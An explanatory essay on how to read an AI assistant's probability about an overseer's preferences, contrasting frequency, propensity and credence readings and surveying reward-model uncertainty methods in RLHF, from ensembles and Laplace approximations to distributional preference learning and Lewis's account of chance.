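# Propensity or credence: how to read an AI system's uncertainty about human preferences

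## What can "80 per cent likely that they want this" mean?

Statisticians and philosophers mostly agree on the rules for combining probabilities but still disagree about what probabilities measure. This disagreement matters in practice for AI systems that use human judgements to learn what people want, because such a system may have to act on a probability about somebody's wishes.

An assistant that tidies old files is about to delete a batch. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that its overseer, a person whose preferences it should serve and who can correct it, would rather be asked first. The overseer made up her mind long ago. She may want to be asked every time because she once lost a folder she needed, or she may find such questions a nuisance. Her preference is a fixed unknown, meaning a quantity with one definite value that the system does not know. If the answer is already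 yes or no, it is puzzling what the 0.8 measures.

People misunderstand even simpler probability statements. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) describes a survey in which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. In Amsterdam, many thought the figure referred to the amount of rain. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain follows in three cases out of ten. In the file example, someone might make a mistake similar to the Amsterdam one and read "0.8" as how strongly the overseer wants to be asked. That would be an intensity, not a probability. She may care a great deal about being asked even if the assistant has very little idea that she does.

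### Three readings of one number

On the frequency reading, 0.8 is the share of cases in some class, called the reference class, that have the feature of interest. It could mean that eight in ten of the assistant's users would rather be asked before a deletion. It could also mean that when the assistant gave 0.8 to a claim about someone's wishes, the claim was true eight times in ten. Counting would settle either statement, so the 0.8 is simply right or wrong. But neither statement is specifically about this overseer, because she is only one member of the class and her answer barely changes the total.

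The choice of reference class matters too. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics examination. Karl's risk of failing could be taken as his failure rate in all his other examinations, or as the failure rate of all the other students in this one. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. The assistant likewise has to choose between what this overseer has wanted in other matters and what other people want when it comes to deleting files.

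Richard von Mises based his mathematical theory of probability on frequencies in endless sequences of trials, so he held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, 2002). By that standard, "80 per cent likely that *she* wants this" has no meaning either, unless it is shorthand for a claim about a class.

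A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-or procedure to produce a given outcome. Understanding Uncertainty's *The propensity approach* gives the example of a coin, whose chance of landing heads depends on what it is made of, how someone throws it, and surrounding factors such as wind and gravity. Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s, after giving up his own frequency view. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (Rosenthal, 2006) summarises it as the claim that probabilities are properties of experimental arrangements. For the assistant, the arrangement might be the whole procedure of training it on human judgements, showing it some evidence about an overseer and reading off a verdict. If that procedure has a propensity of 0.8 to produce a true verdict, the assistant's "80 per cent" is correct, even if nobody records how often its verdicts are true. People who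 test AI models also use "propensity" in a different sense, for a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving or following harmful instructions.

Propensity theorists disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to do. On Popper's earlier view, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land three in about one-sixth of a long series of throws. Ronald Giere held that it has a weak tendency, of strength one-sixth, to land three on a single throw. Giere's view is more tempting for the file example, because the assistant has to decide about a single deletion, not a long series of overseers.

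Credence is degree of belief, or how confident someone is in a proposition given their evidence. Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, treated the theory of probability as "the logic of partial belief". Bruno de Finetti made credence measurable by defining a person's probability for an event by the rate at which they would exchange a guaranteed sum for a prize that depends on the event. On this reading, the 0.8 describes the assistant's state of information about the overseer, assuming for now that a trained system has anything worth calling a belief.

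It is harder to say what makes a credence right or wrong. Nothing in the overseer's head has the value 0.8 for the credence to match. If she does want to be asked, a credence of 1 would have been closer to the truth, but 0.8 may still have been the sensible credence given the evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson similarly points out that a proposed law of nature can be quite improbable on present evidence even though its objective chance of being true is 1. One can fault a credence for ignoring evidence, for clashing with the holder's other credences, or for being far from the truth. Philosophers disagree about how far the evidence settles what a credence should be. Followers of de Finetti require only that a person's credences fit together and that the person revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines the number.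 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the de Finetti view has no counterpart of truth, meaning no requirement that a credence fit the world.

### A class of cases or a set-up

Writers often group frequency and propensity together as "objective" or "physical" probability, in contrast to credence. This is reasonable, since neither depends on what anyone thinks, but it obscures the fact that a frequency is a property of a class of cases while a propensity is a property of a set-up.

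Coins that are rarely tossed illustrate this. A coin that is never tossed has no frequency of heads, but it still has a weight and a shape, and a propensity theorist would say that tossing it would have a definite tendency to give heads. A coin that is tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however fair it is. There can also be a frequency without a matching propensity. The Stanford entry gives the example of a class made up of its author, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on a California beach. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, so the frequency is one-half, but it would be very odd to conclude that the author has a probability of one-half of being under seven feet tall, because the ratio comes from someone's choice of what to list and not from any mechanism.

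Dawid sorts the readings differently, by whether they treat probability as fundamentally an attribute of groups or of individuals. Frequency is a group reading. Credence and propensity, at least in its single-case version, are individual readings, which is the kind most people would want for a statement about one overseer. His complaint that there is little guidance on how to find the value of a propensity, except by running the set-up many times and counting, seems fair. So in practice a developer who claims a propensity of 0.8 for a system will usually be relying on a frequency, and must then argue that today's verdict came from the same set-up that produced the count.

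### A coin under a hand

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. On all three readings, the probability of heads is one-half, so it is easy to overlook that they are about different things. Now she tosses the coin, catches it and covers it with her hand. The share of heads over many tosses has not changed, and an onlooker who saw nothing is as unsure as before. But the toss is over and one face is already up, so it is no longer obvious what would have a tendency towards heads. If she peeks, her credence in heads goes to 1 or 0 while the onlooker's stays at one-half, and neither has made a mistake.

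The overseer's view about her files is like the covered coin. She knows what it is and the assistant does not, and asking her is like lifting the hand.

The readings agree on the number for a fair coin, which hides how they differ. *Probability interpretations*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, instead uses a coin of unknown bias. The first three tosses come up heads, heads, tails. The fourth has landed where nobody can see it yet, and an honest experimenter offers a bet on it that wins $2 on tails and loses $1 on heads.

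- A propensity theorist says that the coin has some definite chance of heads, that three tosses do not reveal it, and that there is no saying whether the bet is fair.
- A frequentist may estimate the long-run share of heads by the share observed so far, two-thirds. The bet then has an expected value of (1/3 × $2) − (2/3 × $1), which is zero, so there is no reason to take it.
- Someone who reads probability as credence, and who began by treating every bias as equally likely, arrives at 3/5 for heads by Laplace's rule of succession. This rule adds one to the count of heads and two to the count of tosses before dividing. The bet is now worth (2/5 × $2) − (3/5 × $1), a gain of 20 cents on average, and she takes it.

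Some of that disagreement comes from the estimating rules and the tiny sample. After 200 heads and 100 tails, the two estimates would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. More data would not remove the difference in subject matter. The frequentist's two-thirds describes a long series of tosses, while the other bettor's 3/5 describes her uncertainty about the one coin that has already landed.

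Arbital gives a starker case, the 98,765th decimal digit of pi. No set-up will produce that digit and repeated trials will not vary it, so the propensity and frequency views make it nonsense to give a probability that the digit is zero. A person who has not looked it up can still be about 10 per cent confident that it is zero, and would risk $1 to win $20 on it.

Real decisions can also depend on facts that are settled but unknown, like the face of a covered coin. On 4 May 2011, three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Obama said in a television interview that "this was still a 55/45 situation", and explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Dawid includes the remark in his collection of puzzling probability statements and says that he would like to know how the President conceived of a 55 per cent probability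 for a one-off event. When Obama gave the order, the success of the raid was still open, since it depended on how the helicopters and soldiers would perform. But whether bin Laden was living in the house was already settled, and everyone there knew the answer.

The remark makes good sense as a credence, a summary of how strongly the intelligence suggested that bin Laden was in the house. It could also be a rough frequency, if somebody had records of past cases with similarly strong evidence and knew that the target had been present in 55 per cent of them. Dawid also asks whether the outcome justified the figure, and it is hard to see how it could have. Bin Laden was in the house, so an adviser who had said 90/10 would have been closer to the truth, but his presence there does not show which of the two figures the evidence had warranted.

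### Prices, coherence and calibration

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was correct, so it helps to have other ways to specify what the probability means. Three terms are mainly useful for this.

A betting price is the amount at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives 0.8 to the claim about the files, and prices tickets accordingly, treats 80 cents as fair. A buyer at that price gains 20 cents if the overseer wants to be asked and loses 80 cents if she does not, so the odds are four to one. De Finetti used betting prices to measure degrees of belief, but the method has known defects. People may bet in ways that hide their opinions, or have one price for buying and another for selling. A dollar also matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire, so philosophers often count the prize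 in units of value to the bettor instead of money. A common fix is to ask which price someone regards as fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. No probability is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. An assistant that gives 0.8 to "she would rather be asked" and 0.3 to "she would not" is incoherent, because exactly one of the claims must be true, so their probabilities should sum to 1 rather than 1.1. An agent that buys and sells bets at prices based on incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens. Coherence doesn't ensure accuracy, though. An assistant that gave the two claims 0.01 and 0.99 would be coherent but might be badly wrong about her.

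Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the share of claims that prove true, over a stated set of claims. If the assistant gives 0.8 to a thousand claims about what people want, and about eight hundred of them are true, it is calibrated at 0.8 on that set. Ramsey had a similar idea when he considered a person who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome from the fact that it is yellow, and asked how confident that person should be. He answered that the best degree of belief is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He was grading the habit over all the toadstools it applies to, each of which is either wholesome or not.

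The choice between the readings therefore determines whether anyone may bet on the assistant's 0.8 and whether a record of past successes supports it. Ramsey observed that in a sense every decision is a bet. Deleting the files without asking is a bet that the overseer does not mind, so the assistant needs a number it can properly use as betting odds for this claim about this person. As for the record, a developer might report that claims the assistant rated at 0.8 came true eight times in ten across many users. If 0.8 is a frequency over those users, the record comes close to measuring it directly. If it is a credence about this overseer, the record is only evidence of how the assistant tends to judge, and she may differ from the other users in ways the assistant can see.

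## Which probabilities does a preference-trained system contain?

The meaning of the assistant's 0.8 depends on what the computation behind it estimates. Systems that learn from human preferences usually estimate how often people pick one output over another. Developers can add components that represent how little the system knows about those people. The probabilities these components produce are of a different kind, even when the numbers are the same.

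### From picks to rewards

Developers mostly collect preferences as comparisons. A language model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the one she likes better. In the file example, output A might be a message asking whether to delete the batch, and output B a note saying that the batch has been deleted. The training record contains the prompt, both outputs and the pick, but usually not who the annotator was or how strongly she felt. The annotator may not be the overseer the finished system will serve.

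A reward model turns these picks into scores. It is a network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, the reward r, for how much people would like that output. The standard link between rewards and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every reward leaves it unchanged. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

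*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward-model methods, describes the usual training rule. For each recorded pair, the network computes the probability P of the annotator's actual choice, and the penalty is −log P. If the network gave A a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.36 if she picked A and 1.20 if she picked B. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

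Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two outputs and 70 pick A. If P now stands for the probability of A, the average penalty is −0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P), which is lowest when P is exactly 0.7. Training therefore pulls P towards the share of annotators who picked A. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) points out that in practice a pair typically gets only one comparison, so the network has to generalise from other pairs. Its 0.7 is then roughly how often annotators picked the output corresponding to A in pairs that the network represents as similar, which makes it an estimated frequency with a reference class that nobody chose or wrote down.

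Developers then train the assistant to produce outputs with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why the output is not a belief about her values

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a choice probability, the probability that a person picks A over B when asked. Suppose the formula is exactly right for one overseer, and her reward for A is 0.85 higher than her reward for B. She will then pick A about 70 per cent of the time. If the system is certain of that difference, its credence that she values A more should be 1. The 30 per cent chance that she picks B reflects wavering or slips in her answers, not the system's uncertainty about her values.

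The two numbers also differ when evidence is limited. Suppose the system has watched her make this choice ten times, she picked A seven times, and every tendency to pick A from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand. Laplace's rule puts the probability that she picks A next time at 8/12, or 0.67. The credence that she favours A, meaning that she picks it more than half the time, is 0.89. If she had picked A 70 times in 100, the probability that she picks A next time would be 0.70 and the credence that she favours A would be above 0.9999.

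An ordinary reward model supplies only the choice probability. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note that standard training gives a single best estimate of the weights and no measure of uncertainty about the learned preferences. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) write that a learner that commits to one fitted hypothesis "pretends full certainty" about it.

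A gap near zero between the two rewards can reflect a well-established fact about how people choose, as when a million comparisons have come out evenly. When the prompt is unlike anything in the training data, the gap may be near zero only because the network was trained on nothing relevant. Some developers nevertheless treat a small gap as a sign of uncertainty, without distinguishing these two situations.

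The formula also poorly fits people whose choices never vary. If someone always picks A, the training penalty keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for A and B grows, so training would widen the gap forever unless developers limit it, for example by penalizing large rewards. The final gap then depends partly on how strong that limit is, not only on the person's choices.

### Adding a posterior over preferences

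A posterior over preferences is a probability distribution over what the overseer wants, given the evidence so far. The textbook method multiplies a prior, the distribution held before seeing the evidence, by how well each possibility predicts the overseer's choices. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually using a distribution over the network's weights or its rewards.

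The most common approach is to train an ensemble of several reward models, or several small output layers on top of one shared language model, from different random starting weights. The mean of their outputs serves as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. If five members output probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for A, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. If all five output 0.7, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is zero.

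An ensemble's random starting weights serve in place of an explicit prior. In a version that *RewardUQ* tests, one penalty keeps each output layer near its own starting point, so that the members stay diverse, and another keeps rewards centred on zero. Without the centring, two members could agree on every difference in reward but appear to disagree because one scores everything five points higher. Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error at about 71 per cent with five members. Variants that use less compute train small add-on modules instead of whole models, or switch off random parts of one network on each pass and measure how much its outputs vary.

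A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It measures how sharply the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. The steeper the rise, the fewer nearby weights would have fit the data about as well. Replacing the penalty with its second-order Taylor expansion turns the posterior into a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the penalty's matrix of second derivatives. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which appears in training as a penalty on large weights.

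The calculation is short if the only unknown is the reward gap between A and B. With 70 picks of A in 100 and a very weak prior, the fitted gap is 0.85 and the curvature is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. The standard deviation is 1/√21, or 0.22, so gaps within one standard deviation of the fitted value give probabilities of choosing A from 0.65 to 0.74. With 7 picks in 10, the curvature is 2.1 and the range widens to 0.54–0.82.

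For a whole language model, H would be far too large to store. Cercola and colleagues therefore compute it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights in their set-up, and hold the lower layers fixed. This is one form of Bayesian last layer. If z is the list of features that the lower layers extract from an output, the reward's standard deviation is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). It is large when the training pairs seldom differed in those features, in which case the result depends mostly on the prior. But the method doesn't account for uncertainty about the features themselves. If the lower layers don't encode that a folder contains tax records, the uncertainty can't increase to reflect that.

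Variational methods approximate the posterior with a distribution from a convenient family, which the network is trained to output. Hong and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, for the choice probability. Given some example judgements, their network outputs a mean and a concentration for a new pair. With a mean of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.23 at a concentration of 3 and 0.03 at a concentration of 300, a difference that the Bradley-Terry output alone cannot represent.

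The proper prior is intractable here, so they substitute a uniform one, Beta(1,1), and reduce its influence as the number of example judgements grows. They prove that if the network could fit each training case freely, the best concentration would be 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a constant that the developers set. This value does not depend on whether the examples agree with one another. A real network shares its weights across cases, so conflicting examples do affect what it learns, but the result shows how much of the stated confidence can come from a design choice.

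Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a variational method to model uncertainty in the two components of the reward, the features of each answer and the weights shared by all answers. They give both Gamma priors, which allow only positive values and here favour solutions with few active features. Ordinary Bradley-Terry is the special case without that uncertainty.

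*RewardUQ* compared four constructions and found that none was best overall. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most. Even with better tuning, these priors would still mostly be choices about weights, made for convenience and not by thinking about overseers.

One response is to work with many priors at once. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe learners that keep a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions, partly because critics doubt that a uniform prior represents ignorance. Suppose the prior for the overseer who picked A seven times in ten counts as two imaginary picks, divided between A and B in any proportion. The probability that she picks A next then ranges from 0.58 to 0.75, whereas the uniform prior gave 0.67.

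### Three ways to arrive at 0.7

Suppose the system's figure for A, the message that asks first, is 0.7. It could come from any of these situations:

- (a) One overseer wavers. She picks A seven times in ten, and the system knows this about her.
- (b) A group of 100 overseers is divided. Each has a steady preference, and 70 of them prefer A.
- (c) One overseer has a steady preference that the system doesn't know. On its evidence, it is 70 per cent confident that she prefers A.

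One new answer affects the number differently in each.

| Source of the 0.7 | Same person next time, if she picked A | Same person next time, if she picked B | Another member of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wavering overseer | 0.7 | 0.7 | no group |
| (b) Divided group | 1 | 0 | 0.70 after an A, 0.71 after a B |
| (c) Unknown steady overseer | 1 | 0 | no group |

The wavering overseer's answer doesn't change the system's probability, because the system already knew her tendency. If it had only estimated the tendency from ten picks, an eleventh would move the estimate from 0.67 to either 0.69 or 0.62. In the divided group, an answer shows that person's preference, but the system learns almost nothing from it about the other 99. If the system meets one of the 100 and doesn't know which one, it is in the position of (c), with a head count as its evidence. But (c) doesn't require a group,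 since the 70 per cent could be based on hints in the overseer's old messages.

The variance of the answer can be split to show part of the difference. Let Y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if she picks B, and let p be the probability of A for that particular person. In all three situations the variance of Y is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The law of total variance divides it:

Var(Y) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p)

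E[p(1−p)] is the average variance of a person's picks once p is known, and Var(p) is the variance of p. They equal E[p] − E[p²] and E[p²] − E[p]², so their sum is E[p] − E[p]², which is 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.21 whenever E[p] = 0.7.

For the wavering overseer, p is 0.7 with certainty, so the split is 0.21 + 0. In the divided group, p is 1 for 70 people and 0 for the other 30, so the split is 0 + 0.21. For the unknown steady overseer, p is 1 with credence 0.7 and 0 with credence 0.3, which also gives 0 + 0.21. The formula therefore distinguishes wavering from the other two cases, but gives the same split for a divided group and for ignorance about one person. Var(p) measures how people differ in the group and what the system doesn't know about the steady overseer, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what p ranges over.

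Real cases are usually mixed. Suppose three-quarters of users pick A nine times in ten and the rest pick it one time in ten. The overall rate is again 0.7, and the variance splits into 0.09 from variation in each user's own choices and 0.12 from differences between users. If a new user picks A once, the probability that she picks it next time rises to 0.87. If she picks B, it falls to 0.30.

Ordinary preference data cannot show which of these mixtures is correct. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous, one-off picks determine only the overall rate at which people choose A. A rate of 0.7 fits a population where each person picks A 70 per cent of the time equally as well as one where 70 per cent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. It also fits a population where 40 per cent firmly prefer A and the other 60 per cent have no preference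 but pick at random because the interface forces a choice. If two such populations call for different actions, any test that uses only these picks will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Their remedy is to ask the same person twice. Two different annotators disagree 42 per cent of the time both in a population of waverers and in one split between people with steady, opposing preferences. A waverer also disagrees with herself 42 per cent of the time, while a steady person never does, and people in the nine-in-ten mixture above do so 18 per cent of the time. Letting annotators abstain identifies those with no preference. The proof assumes that a person's repeat answer is independent of her first, given her underlying tendency. An annotator who remembers her first answer and sticks to it would look steadier than she is. They checked their results only on synthetic data.

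### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers call the two parts of such a split aleatoric and epistemic. As Shaker and Hüllermeier define them, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as in a coin flip, and more information cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information. A model's estimate of E[p(1−p)] serves as the aleatoric part and its estimate of Var(p) as the epistemic part.

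Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correspond only roughly to propensity and credence. Credence covers both kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of one-half in heads, and all of her uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric. The epistemic part is also a variance rather than a degree of belief. For the unknown steady overseer, the credence that she prefers A is 0.7, while the epistemic part is 0.21, which indicates how far that credence could still move.

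What counts as irreducible depends on the system's input. If the system sees only prompts and anonymous picks from the divided group, more data won't move the 0.7, and the whole 0.21 looks like randomness. If the data also identifies each annotator, the same 0.21 becomes epistemic, since one question to each person would remove it. The overseers' tendencies are the same in both cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) labels variability between annotators aleatoric. This is reasonable for a system that must treat everyone alike, but misleading for one that serves a single overseer who has never wavered.

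### What the estimates leave out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are too low, even on their own terms. They give two arguments, both based on the fact that a model can be wrong in ways that its own spread doesn't reflect.

The more serious problem is bias, meaning systematic error that remains after averaging over many training runs. Developers discourage networks from fitting overly complicated patterns, so a network may smooth over a real pattern, and the error then looks like noise in the data. The paper tested this by training ensembles on an artificial curve that was nearly noiseless but hard to learn on the left, and noisy but easy to learn on the right. On the left, the ensemble's predictions were wrong and it estimated substantial noise. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low because its members made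 the same mistake and therefore agreed.

These experiments used numerical predictions, but it is easy to construct a similar failure for preferences. Suppose the overseer always wants the assistant to ask about folders with financial records and never about others. A reward model that fails to learn this rule may assign a probability of 0.7 to every folder. If every member of an ensemble fails in this way, they will all assign 0.7, and the overseer's consistent preferences will look inconsistent. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work which found that members of reward-model ensembles can share failure modes.

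The other argument concerns variance. A trained model depends on which data the developer collected and on accidents of training, such as the starting weights. An ensemble whose members all learn from the same data captures only the variation due to those accidents. The paper tests this by drawing 20 fresh datasets from the artificial curve and training ten models on each. These models varied considerably more than the members of a ten-model ensemble trained on one dataset. Ensembles that resample their data also captured too little of the variation.

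A Bayesian could object that this benchmark is the wrong one. Variation across datasets that might have come up is a propensity of the training procedure, whereas a posterior should depend only on the data that did come up. This seems a good reply to the variance argument if the aim is a credence about one overseer. It doesn't answer the bias argument, because a posterior that rules out the overseer's true pattern is wrong about her on any reading. The paper's advice to treat these estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove is therefore sensible, though a low estimate gives little reassurance.

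### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) is the best-known early treatment of the divided group in RLHF. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, including who the annotator was, which instructions she followed, and random slips in her judgement.

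Their main theorem shows that ordinary Bradley-Terry training on such data, given unlimited comparisons between evenly sampled pairs, ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users are well-off and lose one unit of benefit from seeing it, while 20 per cent are poor and gain ten, the average benefit is +1.2 units. But four users in five pick the answer without the information, so training ranks that answer higher. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

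They propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. They tried it on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in reward when they trained on the helpfulness half and 77 per cent when they trained on the harmlessness half. When they trained on both halves together, without labels to tell them apart, it accounted for 53 per cent, and this drop revealed that the data mixed two standards.

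According to the paper, this distribution does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and it can stay wide however much data arrives. It describes variation in the picks, so it is closer to a frequency than to a credence, and it isn't a posterior over one overseer's preferences. Because hidden context includes random slips, a wide distribution can come from people who waver as well as from a divided group. Saravanan and colleagues later made this ambiguity precise.

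Later work has mostly tried to model individual annotators. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a modest step, which is to give each annotator a number for how reliably her choices follow a shared set of rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes this approach and quantifies the uncertainty in the shared rewards. The approach suits annotators who differ in care or expertise, but not an overseer who finds questions a nuisance when most people welcome them, because it would treat her different preference as unreliability.

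*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a signal and looking for distinct types of user behind it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type its own reward function and infers a new person's reward function from a few of her comparisons. This inference is the step from 0.7 to 0.87 or 0.30 in the mixed example above. Population frequencies become a starting credence about her, which her answers then revise.

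Other researchers look for more informative data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies asking the same user about the same task more than once, because single comparisons yield only the average chance of winning. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to choose, based on a psychological model in which stronger preferences tend to produce quicker decisions.

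Mixed preferences may also disrupt methods that use epistemic uncertainty to choose the next comparison. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that such a method, built for a single annotator, often helped with simulated answers but did no better than choosing questions at random with crowd-sourced ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences may have been divided.

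Much depends on whether the dataset records who made each comparison. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset came from about 115 annotators, but according to *MixDPO* (2026) the public release doesn't identify the annotator behind each comparison. For newer datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment, the latter with 3,196 annotators, researchers sought more varied people and recorded information about them.

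## Can a settled preference have a propensity?

The overseer in the file example had already decided what she wanted before the assistant reached the batch. So anyone who reads the assistant's 0.8 as a propensity has to identify something that still has a 0.8 tendency to turn out one way.

### Chance and time

The classic source for this objection is *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), by the philosopher David Lewis. By "chance" he means a single-case propensity, and he holds that it changes over time and that "what's past is no longer chancy." Suppose someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, drop to 26 per cent by 11:30 after some bad turns, and climb to 78 per cent by 11:45. She reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100 per cent.

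He derives this from a rule that links chance to credence, which he calls the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable credence function before any evidence comes in, and let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. Let E be any admissible information, meaning information that bears on A only by way of A's chance. Then

C(A | X and E) = x

Someone who is sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads, and has no inside information about the toss, should be 50 per cent confident of heads. Lewis counts facts about the world up to time t as admissible evidence at t, meaning that knowing them should not move a person's confidence away from the known chance. If A is itself such a fact, it can be part of that evidence. The credence in A given A is 1, so the chance of A at t must also be 1. If A is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives A a chance of 0. If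 A is "she would rather be asked" and t is the present, her preference is already a fact, so the chance of A is 1 or 0 and cannot be 0.8.

People do say afterwards that the walker "had a 42 per cent chance". Lewis takes them to mean the chance at the start of the period in question. We could similarly talk about the chance, on the morning before the overseer lost her folder, that she would come to want such questions. That chance may have been quite low, and it's no guide to what she wants now that she has lost the folder.

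Lewis's account can treat the 0.8 as a credence. He imagines someone who is unsure about a coin, with 27 per cent credence that its chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62 per cent. The assistant is in a similar position but with only two candidate chances, 1 and 0. Its average is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8, which is neither of the candidate chances. The assistant's figure is also easier to shift than a credence based on a known chance. Records of earlier tosses shouldn't change the credence of someone who is certain that a coin is fair, but one old message from the overseer could raise the assistant's credence from 0.8 to nearly 1.

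Some philosophers reject the premise that chance depends on time. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, discusses Carl Hoefer's objection that it is strange to call the result of a toss admissible, since nothing could bear more directly on how the coin landed. On Hoefer's view, a fair coin tossed yesterday still has a one-half chance of having landed heads, but we disregard that chance because we have better evidence. Eagle thinks arguments about admissibility can't settle the dispute, because each side will classify past facts to suit its own view of chance. Toby Handfield instead equates chance with the degree of belief that the best identifiable adviser would recommend, given the available information. Past facts that nobody can discover might then have chances between 0 and 1, or no defined chance at all.

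Neither alternative helps the assistant much. If Hoefer is right, there may be a timeless chance that this woman would come to want questions, but the assistant should override that chance whenever it has better evidence. Handfield counts information as available if a suitable investigation would produce it, and here the assistant would only need to ask the overseer one question. Eagle himself concludes that our past is not a matter of chance, although this isn't true by definition.

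### Causes before effects

Paul Humphreys raised a separate difficulty in 1985, now known as Humphreys' paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a fallible medical test. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive result has no propensity to have come from a sick patient, because the illness came first and helped to cause the result. Yet Bayes' theorem, which follows from the ordinary rules of probability, uses the probability of the result given the illness to calculate the probability of the illness given the result. Propensities therefore seem either to break the ordinary rules or to be unable to supply all the probabilities the rules require.

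The overseer's preference is like the illness, and her choices are like the test results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer who wants to be asked picks the message that asks first 90 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't want to be asked picks it 30 per cent of the time. Both figures can be propensities, because what she wants helps to cause what she picks. But the assistant has seen the pick and needs the probability of the preference. If p is the prior probability that she wants to be asked, then

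P(wants to be asked | pick) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p))

This comes to 0.43 if p is 0.2, 0.75 if p is 0.5, and 0.92 if p is 0.8. It comes to 0.8 only if p is about 0.57. The two propensities determine only that the pick multiplies the odds by three, so the starting odds have to come from another source.

According to Lyon's *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, propensity theorists can escape the original paradox by adopting Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which treat conditional probability as basic, and denying that any propensities run backwards. But Lyon argues that a more general problem remains, because the standard axiom systems sometimes require a probability connecting two events that have no propensity relation. In any case, a theory with no backward propensities would not give the assistant the probability it needs.

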